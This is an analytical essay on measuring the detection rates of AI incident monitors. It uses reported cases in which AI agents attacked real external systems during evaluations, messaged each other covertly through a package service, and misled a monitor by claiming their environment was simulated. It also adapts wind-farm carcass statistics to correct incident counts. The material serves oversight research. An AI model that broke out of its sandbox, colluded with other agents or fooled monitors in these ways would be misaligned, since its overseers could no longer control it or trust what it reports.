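- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it realised that the system was real.
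- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems when it could not abort its task.

### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

Routine monitoring had found none of these incidents. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have had internet access, and found the first three incidents within a day. The two affected organisations it had been able to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

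The fourth incident was in transcripts that the first scan had left out. It happened in January, although Anthropic had reported that the earliest incidents were in April. The incomplete list of transcripts had made the problem look smaller and more recent than it was.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 per cent, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

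The wider search found all four known incidents, which serve the same purpose as tagged animals in a recapture study. By the earlier rule for perfect scores, the 95 per cent lower bound on the search's detection rate is only 47 per cent. At that rate, finding four incidents would imply a total of eight or nine, so four or five could still be undiscovered.

Even this bound assumes the four cases are independent. The Opus 4.7 incident consisted of four runs, and counting each run separately would give seven successes instead of four and raise the bound to 65 per cent. But the same outside company had built all the exercises, and each incident began with the same kind of configuration error. If the incidents count as only one independent case, the bound falls to 5 per cent.

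The bound is invalid if Anthropic designed the search with these four incidents in mind. It planned the wider search after finding the fourth incident, and if a trial version had missed one of the four, staff would presumably have adjusted it. A search adjusted to find all four will find them however many other incidents it misses. The four may also be easier to find than average, because an earlier search of similar records had already found them.

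A fairer test would add invented incidents that vary in the type of exercise, the configuration error and the harm, written by people who did not design the search. If the search found all 59 out of 59 such incidents, that would support a detection rate of at least 95 per cent for similar incidents.

The result also applies only to the transcripts Anthropic searched. In late July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. rud.is reports that models acted against real targets on the internet in ten of those runs. The Institute discovered this itself, and Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published its August risk report.

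The same arithmetic gives an upper bound on the detection rate of the routine monitoring that found none of the four incidents. If it had a 53 per cent chance of finding each one independently, it would miss all four only about 5 per cent of the time, so its true detection rate for such incidents was probably lower. This estimate leaves out any attack that monitoring stopped before it became serious.

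### Running the monitors on real incidents

Anthropic also ran several monitors on the records of the first three incidents to see what they would have caught. The table shows the share of each model's turns or actions that the monitors flagged or blocked.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Auto-mode classifier | 66% | 55% | 7% |
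| Offline monitor | About 1% | About 50% | Incident flagged |

The cyber classifiers, which stop customers from using Claude for hacking, would have blocked all three incidents. But they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (roughly 5,000 words), probably because the instructions described an attack. Most harmless capture-the-flag exercises would also trigger them, so Anthropic does not use them in cybersecurity evaluations.

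The auto-mode classifier checks an agent's actions in Claude Code before they take effect. After three refusals in a row, it asks the user whether to continue. If refusals were independent, it would ask after about 7 actions on average at a refusal rate of 66 per cent, 11 at 55 per cent and 3,100 at 7 per cent. Real refusals probably come in clusters, but the difference is large enough to support Anthropic's conclusion that auto mode would have dealt with the first two incidents and mostly failed on the third. Anthropic suggests that the third run looked unusually like a normal exercise, which the classifier had instructions not to block.

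The offline monitor looks for sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour. It would have caught the Opus 4.7 and research model incidents, but probably not the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic considers the most worrying. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to treat the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning, leaving only the instructions, actions and results, the share flagged rose from about 1 per cent to about 50 per cent.

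A flag rate of 1 per cent would hardly have made the attack stand out. In April, Anthropic's monitors were flagging about the same share of ordinary internal traffic.

The offline monitor caught two of three incidents, which is too small a sample to estimate its detection rate, since the exact 95 per cent interval runs from 9 to 99 per cent. But the Mythos 5 miss shows that the earlier planted cases were incomplete. In April, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged 97 to 100 per cent of two planted sets. The monitors have changed since then, but a monitor that could be misled by the kind of reasoning in the Mythos 5 incident would not have scored so well on a set that contained much of it.

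Anthropic's tests of the models themselves had a similar gap. The incidents combined mixed signals about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise with that combination, because nobody had thought to include it.

The same monitor's measured miss rate can vary widely with the choice of planted cases. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) measured miss rates from under 1 per cent to 23 per cent for one former production monitor, depending on which planted cases they used.

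The research model's incident also shows how much detection can depend on luck. The offline monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not noticed its harm and written about it. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the middle of the incident, it usually continued the attack. A monitor that relies on such admissions would probably miss many of those runs.

These results assume that the monitor reads the record at all. Rud.is reports that the cyber incidents in Anthropic's August risk report all occurred in traffic of which only 0.2 per cent was sampled. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so suppose one contained 1,000 actions, each with a 0.2 per cent chance of being read. If the monitor flags half of the actions it reads, it has a 63 per cent chance of flagging at least one action in the run. If it flags 1 per cent of the actions it reads, as in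 the Mythos 5 incident, the chance is 2 per cent.

### Cases that employees had already reported

OpenAI had earlier compared its monitor with a different set of real cases, the ones its employees had reported. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the monitor, which was based on the model GPT-5.4 Thinking and had read tens of millions of internal coding records over five months. The monitor flagged all the cases that employees had reported, along with others that nobody had reported.

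This tagging test can mislead because, as GovAI pointed out, employees may notice only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose agents misbehave 1,000 times, 200 times blatantly and 800 times subtly, and employees report 20 of the blatant cases and none of the subtle ones. A monitor that catches every blatant case and a quarter of the subtle ones will catch all 20 reported cases, but only 40 per cent of all cases.

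OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor missed in real traffic, and that it would need more targeted tests to do so. It also reported that the monitor scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but noted that the test was easier than real use in several ways.

A reader of *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a post by an OpenAI researcher who worked on the system, asked in the discussion how the monitor would cope with attacks designed to evade it. The researcher replied that a model would first have to devise such an attack, and that the monitor should be able to detect the planning in the model's written reasoning, which current models seem unable to control. The researcher added that testing the monitor against models trained to obscure their reasoning was a high priority.

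The Mythos 5 incident weakens this defence because it shows that a model can evade a monitor without planning to. Anthropic found no attempt by the model to conceal its actions. The monitor could read the model's reasoning but was still misled, because the model's mistaken or biased account made a real attack look like part of an exercise.

The comparison would be more informative if the two searches relied on different evidence. A company could start from deleted files, unexplained outages or strange network traffic instead of asking employees which conversations looked suspicious. It could then trace each incident to an agent and check whether the monitor had flagged it. This search would not depend on how a conversation was worded, but it would miss misbehaviour that caused no visible damage, so the estimate would apply mainly to failures with consequences.

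### Eight weeks before recognition

OpenAI's monitoring of coding agents did not cover the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack, but people and security tools still noticed signs of trouble. In the main evaluation, ExploitGym, models had to exploit flaws in software. Agents that were supposed to work separately had learned to leave each other messages in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages, and they also used it to reach the internet.

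OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the sequence of events. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026.

| Date | What someone noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and gaining forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response still did not know about the message board |
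| 27 June | A security tool detected a scan of the internal network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed an Artifactory outage | Staff took the service offline and made repairs, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in affected its data |
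| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity linked to Artifactory accounts | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in the next day |

The first observation, in May, came about eight weeks before the discovery that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. It revealed two of the behaviours that later made the attack possible, though the attack had not yet happened. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week later.

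Whether the pipeline detected this incident depends on the deadline and what counts as detection. It succeeded weeks before the attack if detection means that a tool or a person noticed something wrong, but failed if detection means recognising the attack within a day. A planted test that stopped at the first alert would have counted the warning of 27 June as a success.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's current monitors, which read the models' reasoning, would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The test used real records, which makes it more realistic than a staged attack. But when OpenAI reviewed past runs, it used what it had learned from the investigation to improve its monitors' recall for this kind of behaviour. If the deployed monitors benefited from the same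 work, their result shows how well they recognise an incident their developers have already studied.

Staff would also have had to act on an earlier alert for it to help. They received the alert of 27 June two weeks before the breach but let the evaluation continue. OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false positive. A company testing this rule would have to plant cases that look ambiguous to responders, since they wouldn't hesitate over an obvious attack.

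The incident's size makes it a poor guide to smaller ones. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes were involved between 7 and 13 July. A monitor with a 1 per cent chance of flagging each agent's record independently would almost certainly flag at least one of the 1,200, but would have only a 1 per cent chance of catching a similar failure by a single agent. Large incidents are therefore more likely to become known, and a monitor tested only on known incidents may do much worse on small ones.

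### Turning missed incidents into tests

Despite these problems, planted cases are an easy way to expose a weak detector. Ten transcripts in which a model attacks a real system while claiming that the system is simulated could have revealed the offline monitor's weakness before anyone was harmed. If the monitor had missed all ten, its detection rate for such cases would almost certainly have been below about 26 per cent. An operator can repeat the test whenever the monitor changes, but may wait months for another real incident.

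Every real miss can also become a new planted case. Anthropic's pre-release tests now include an exercise with a configuration error and no permitted solution. Anthropic also now runs an extra offline classifier for incidents like these, and has built a live monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment or use unexpected internet access. The monitor reliably catches the behaviour in the recorded incidents, so it would probably block a close repetition.

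That result is not a new overall detection rate, because Anthropic built the monitor in response to the incidents. To test whether the monitor also catches other cases, a separate team could write variations on the incidents and keep them from the monitor's developers. A variation might replace the cybersecurity exercise with an accounting task, or have the model claim that the user had given permission instead of claiming that nothing was real. If the monitor caught the original cases but missed the variations, its developers would not have fixed the underlying weakness.

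Fixing one gap in a monitor can also create another. Removing the model's reasoning from the monitor's input made the Mythos 5 attack much easier to detect, but the offline monitor caught the research model largely because of what that model had written in its reasoning. A monitor without access to the reasoning would probably miss that incident. Running monitors with and without the reasoning should catch both incidents, but would also produce more false alarms for the filters and reviewers to handle.

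Operators can look for some of the missing features before an incident occurs. After the attacks, Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training records and found that in about 0.025 per cent of episodes, or one in 4,000, the model had justified reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that its environment was simulated. The environments in those episodes were simulated, and the behaviour was milder than in the real attack, but the episodes could have supplied test cases with the kind of reasoning that later misled the monitor.

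According to OpenAI's records, ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These made up 22 per cent of the evaluation but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. This suggests that a tester who spread staged failures evenly across all the tasks would put too few in the unsolved ones, where the trouble was concentrated.

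An operator with enough past misses can roughly estimate the chance that the next one will have a new cause. Suppose it has traced 20 missed incidents to their causes, and eight of those causes have occurred only once. A standard estimate, developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, divides eight by 20 to give a 40 per cent chance that the next miss will have a new cause. Tests based on the 20 known misses would not cover that cause. The estimate applies only to misses that are eventually discovered, and those that never are may have quite different causes.

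## Correcting an AI incident count with a planted detection rate

Suppose a company confirmed 12 AI incidents last year. During the year a tester also inserted 50 staged failures into the logs, and reviewers escalated 27 of them. That is 54 per cent, the share of inserted transcripts that passed the monitor, filters and reviewers in the earlier worked example. The pipeline covers 60 per cent of the company's AI activity. The estimated total is

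N ≈ x/(c × p) = 12/(0.6 × 0.54) ≈ 37

where x is the number of confirmed incidents, c the coverage and p the planted detection rate. About 25 incidents therefore went unrecorded, roughly 10 in monitored activity and 15 outside it. With only 50 planted cases, the exact 95 per cent interval for p runs from about 39 to 68 per cent, which puts the total between 29 and 51.

Ecologists routinely make this kind of correction at wind farms. They count the dead birds and bats that searchers find, plant carcasses to learn how many the searchers overlook and how many scavengers remove, and adjust for ground that nobody searches. Their experience is useful here because they have faced most of the same difficulties.

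### Adding the other uncertainties

The range of 29 to 51 treats the count of 12 incidents as fixed. If that count can vary by chance and each incident has a 32.4 per cent chance of confirmation, a count of 12 is compatible with totals from 22 to 59. This range is wider than the one from the planted test, so planting more cases would not make the estimate very precise.

The calculation also assumes that incidents are equally common in monitored and unmonitored activity. If they are k times as common in the unmonitored part, the estimate becomes

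N ≈ (x/p) × [1 + k(1 − c)/c]

Staged failures inserted into the logs provide no information about k. To estimate k, the company would have to examine some of the activity it does not normally monitor.

Finally, real incidents may be harder to find than staged ones. Let r be the detection rate for real incidents divided by the rate for planted cases, both measured in monitored activity. Then

N ≈ x/(c × p × r)

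Real and planted incidents are equally easy to catch when r is 1. If r is 0.5, the pipeline catches 27 per cent of the real incidents it monitors, and the estimated total doubles to 74.

| Assumption | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| Central case (k = 1, r = 1) | 37 |
| Incidents half as common in unmonitored activity | 30 |
| Incidents twice as common in unmonitored activity | 52 |
| Real incidents half as likely to be found (r = 0.5) | 74 |
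| Both of the last two | 104 |

The software studies described earlier give very different values of r. It was about 1.03 for the Space program, 0.96 for the language models that reviewed hardware designs, and zero for the fuzzers, although the settings of the fuzzer experiment exaggerated the difference.

### What could supply r

Planted cases can only measure p. Measuring r requires real incidents that somebody has found without relying on the pipeline.

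One source is a random audit of records that the pipeline did not escalate, but missed incidents are rare, so the audit may find none. Suppose the monitored activity consists of a million records, each containing at most one incident. The pipeline has missed about 10 incidents if r is 1 and about 32 if r is 0.5. An auditor who reads 10,000 random records has a 90 per cent chance of finding no missed incidents in the first case and a 72 per cent chance in the second, so finding none hardly distinguishes the two cases. Sampling risky activity more heavily, as described earlier, would help.

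Incidents found by another route are more informative. If customer complaints reveal 20 incidents in monitored activity, and the pipeline had already escalated 6 of them, its detection rate for those incidents is 30 per cent and r is 0.30/0.54, or about 0.56. The interval for r is wide, from about 0.2 to 1.0, even before allowing for the uncertainty in p. The incidents that customers notice may also be easier or harder for the pipeline to detect than the rest. The company can use incidents discovered later in the same way if it kept a record of what the pipeline did at the time.

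The company should not simply add such finds to the 12 and divide by the same detection chance. *Some Approaches to Accounting for Incidental Carcass Discoveries in Non-Monitored Years* (Dalthorp, Rabie and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem at wind farms, where maintenance workers sometimes find carcasses outside the formal searches. The estimate from those searches already allows for carcasses the searchers missed, and nobody usually knows how likely a worker is to find one.

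Dalthorp and colleagues simulated one year of formal searches with a 15 per cent detection chance, followed by four years without any. They compared three treatments of the workers' finds: leaving them out, using them only as a minimum for the total, and counting them with an assumed detection chance. The first two are statistically valid. The third is more accurate if the assumed chance is right, but can be badly wrong if, for example, the assumed chance is 5 per cent and the true chance is 0.5 per cent.

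Mandatory reporting sometimes provides a nearly complete count for comparison. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared the AI Incident Database's self-driving incidents with the collisions that companies must report to California. The database recorded 0 to 4 incidents a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions. The two series were only weakly correlated (0.12), and reporting delays did not explain the difference. The database records what the media report, and many collisions are probably too minor to make the news, so the comparison does not give a clean detection rate. But it suggests that multiplying the database's count by a constant would not recover the real trend.

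Ecologists have measured part of r directly. Wind farms often plant game bird carcasses because dead raptors, such as eagles and hawks, are hard to obtain. *Game bird carcasses are less persistent than raptor carcasses* (Hallingstad, Riser-Espinoza and colleagues, 2023) combines results from 240 game birds and 239 raptors placed at six wind farms with data from other sites. Over a 30-day search interval, the average probability that a carcass was still there ranged from 0.16 to 0.79 for game birds and 0.44 to 0.99 for raptors, depending on place and season.

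Here r is greater than 1, because the real cases stay available to searchers longer than the planted ones, so an estimate based on game birds would be too high. Hallingstad and colleagues built a model that predicts how long raptor carcasses persist from how long game bird carcasses do, so that other sites can correct for the difference. An AI company could similarly run staged failures and the records of known real incidents through the same pipeline, though the known incidents are only those that somebody found.

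A value of r from one organisation may not suit another. Wilson, Hulka and Bennun (2022), in *A review of raptor carcass persistence trials*, estimated a year's deaths from an invented set of 12 raptor carcasses, using persistence rates from different sites. The estimate ranged from 22 to 47 with searches every 28 days, but only from 22 to 37 with searches every 14 days, because fewer carcasses disappeared between searches and the borrowed rate mattered less. A company can likewise reduce its dependence on an uncertain r by finding more of its incidents.

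### The Bayesian version

A Bayesian calculation combines these uncertainties by giving each unknown quantity a probability distribution. If every value of p is equally likely before the test, then 27 finds and 23 misses give p a beta distribution with parameters 28 and 24. Its 95 per cent range is about 40 to 67 per cent. The tester must also choose a *prior* for r, a distribution that expresses what they believe about it before seeing the incident count. If g = c × p × r is the chance that the company confirms an incident, the distribution for the total is

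P(N | x) ∝ π(N) ∬ C(N, x) gˣ (1 − g)ᴺ⁻ˣ f(p) h(r) dp dr

where π(N) is the prior on the total, f(p) the beta distribution and h(r) the prior on r. The integral averages the probability of confirming x incidents out of N over all plausible values of p and r. Dalthorp (2024), in *Wildlife Mortality Estimator for Low Fatality Rates and Imperfect Detection*, provides software for wind farms that uses a similar calculation, with a beta distribution for the detection chance and corrections for the area and the part of the year that the searches cover.

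The next table uses π(N) = 1/N, which treats a total between 20 and 40 as about as likely as one between 40 and 80. Coverage stays at 60 per cent and k at 1. In the last column, the tester considers r equally likely to be 1, 0.5 or 0.25. Each row assumes the pipeline finds 54 per cent of the planted cases.

| Planted cases | 95% range for p | 95% range for the total if r is 1 | 95% range for the total if r is uncertain |
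|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40–67% | 22–62 | 25–220 |
| 500 | 50–58% | 22–57 | 25–210 |
| 5,000 | 53–55% | 22–57 | 25–210 |

Planting 100 times as many cases determines p almost exactly but barely changes the range for the total when r is uncertain. If an audit showed that r was close to 1, the upper limit for the total would fall from about 220 to 62 with only the original 50 planted cases.

The 12 incidents do not help to determine r either. With the 1/N prior, every value of g fits the count equally well once N is free to vary, so the distribution for r stays as the tester chose it. Statisticians face the same problem with under-reported diseases and other events. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) explains that only additional assumptions can separate the true rate from the reporting rate, since it is always possible that every event was reported.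 *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) used an informative prior to separate the two rates for tuberculosis in Brazil, where no complete local counts of cases were available.

A larger test of the same kind cannot replace this information. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) tested an automatic scorer that looked for unsupported claims in language models' answers about invented films, cities and scientists. Another language model confirmed 68 per cent of the scorer's flags in a sample weighted towards difficult answers, but 87 per cent in a balanced sample. Enlarging the first sample would have made the first figure more precise, but would not have shown how the scorer performed on the balanced sample.

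### When the company finds no incidents

If the company confirms no incidents, the simple formula gives zero, so an upper limit is more useful. The limit is the largest N for which the chance of missing every incident, (1 − g)ᴺ, is at least 5 per cent. With g at 32.4 per cent, the limit is 7 incidents. It rises to 16 if r is 0.5 and to 35 if r is 0.25.

The *Evidence of Absence Software User Guide* (Dalthorp, Huso and colleagues, 2014) similarly says that finding no carcasses is convincing evidence of few deaths only if searchers would have found almost every carcass.

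The prior on N matters more when there are no finds. The 1/N prior used above gives infinite weight to a total of zero, so the company would conclude with certainty that no incidents had occurred. Some optional priors in Dalthorp's software do the same, and the software gives a warning about them. Its default prior avoids this by giving a total of m the weight √(m + 1) − √m. With g at 32.4 per cent and no finds, the default prior gives a 61 per cent probability of no incidents and a 95 per cent upper limit of 4. A prior that gives every total equal weight has an upper limit of 7.

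In *Estimating wind-turbine-caused bird and bat fatality when zero carcasses are observed* (2015), Huso, Dalthorp and Dail found that the prior clearly affected the upper limit when the detection chance was below about 15 per cent, and hardly mattered when it was above about 45 per cent. The company's detection chance of 32.4 per cent lies between these values, but an r of 0.5 would reduce it to about 16 per cent.

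Severe incidents are often rare enough to cause similar difficulties. If one of the 12 confirmed incidents was severe, the formula gives about three severe incidents in total, but anything from 1 to 14 is compatible with that single find. The company should also measure the detection rate for severe cases separately, because reviewers may recognise them more easily than minor ones. Dividing by the overall rate would then overestimate the number of severe incidents. Weighting each find by one over its own detection chance, as described earlier, allows for this.

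### Incidents with no chance of detection

Some incidents leave no trace that the pipeline could find. The count would be the same whether there were ten of these or ten thousand, so it sets no upper limit on their number. Any upper limit in a Bayesian estimate comes entirely from the prior.

The choice of prior can hide this problem. The table above assumed that r was at least 0.25. Suppose the tester instead considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Even ignoring p and the chance variation in the count, the total, 37/r, then has a median of 74 and a 2.5 per cent chance of exceeding 1,480. Its average is infinite because values of r close to zero contribute so much. A company that has no evidence against a very low r should report an estimate for the kinds of incident it can detect, and list the kinds it cannot.

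Similarly, the central estimate includes 15 incidents in unmonitored activity only because it assumes that k is 1.

### False alarms among the confirmed incidents

If 3 of the 12 confirmed incidents were false alarms, the estimate would fall from 37 to 28. A second reviewer could check all 12.

When a language model has labelled thousands of records, checking every flag may be impractical. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. In terms of detection and false alarms, it is

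true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate)/(detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless records that the model flags. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the detection rate and the false-alarm rate in its denominator are close together, that is, when the model is poor at distinguishing real cases from harmless ones.

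The correction is also imprecise when these rates are measured on small samples. In one of Crayton's comparisons, the scorer found unsupported claims 11.3 percentage points more often after one prompt than after another. Correcting for the scorer's errors, which were measured on 48 answers per prompt, reduced the difference to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. When another language model rated the same answers directly, the difference was 7.0 points.

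### Two published counts

A 2026 study of 8,600 coding-agent sessions used a language model to judge whether agents had weakened or skipped checks on their own work. The model flagged severe cases in 1.9 per cent of the public sessions, but the corrected share depends heavily on its false-alarm rate. Suppose the model detects 60 per cent of severe cases. If it also wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the other sessions, the corrected share is 2.4 per cent. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent, the corrected share is 1.5 per cent. If it wrongly flags 1.9 per cent, the result would be consistent with no severe cases.

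The researchers used a second model to challenge every severe case, which should have kept false alarms low but may also have removed real cases. They checked the judge against a small set of hand-labelled sessions. To correct the count, they would need to report the judge's detection rate on sessions with known severe cases and its false-alarm rate on a large random sample of harmless sessions. They would also need to allow for clustering, because almost half of the severe cases came from one user.

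Even a corrected share would apply only to sessions like those in the sample. The public sessions came from *SWE-chat*, a collection of open-source developers' sessions found in public repositories. Developers who work on private company code may give agents different tasks and rules.

Public incident registries are further from a usable estimate. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source for reports about AI agents and found 602 candidates, which came to 487 records after they merged duplicates. They reject using the overlap between sources for tagging because the sources are neither independent nor randomly sampled. They add that duplicate reports cannot show how many events nobody disclosed or found.

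The 487 records are also not all AI incidents. Only 184 involved actual harm, while most of the rest were security weaknesses that researchers had reported or demonstrated. A campaign with many victims counts as one record, and the registry has no data on how much people used the agents. Kumar and colleagues therefore advise against using it to estimate failure rates. (They also disclose that their employer sells security products for AI agents.)

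Planting test articles could measure how many published reports the registry's search misses. The registry contains 87 records of failures that caused actual harm without an attacker. If the test showed that the search finds 80 per cent of published reports, there would be about 109 such events in published sources. The total would be about 218 if half of all such events become public, but about 2,200 if only one in 20 does. The test cannot show which share is closer to the truth.
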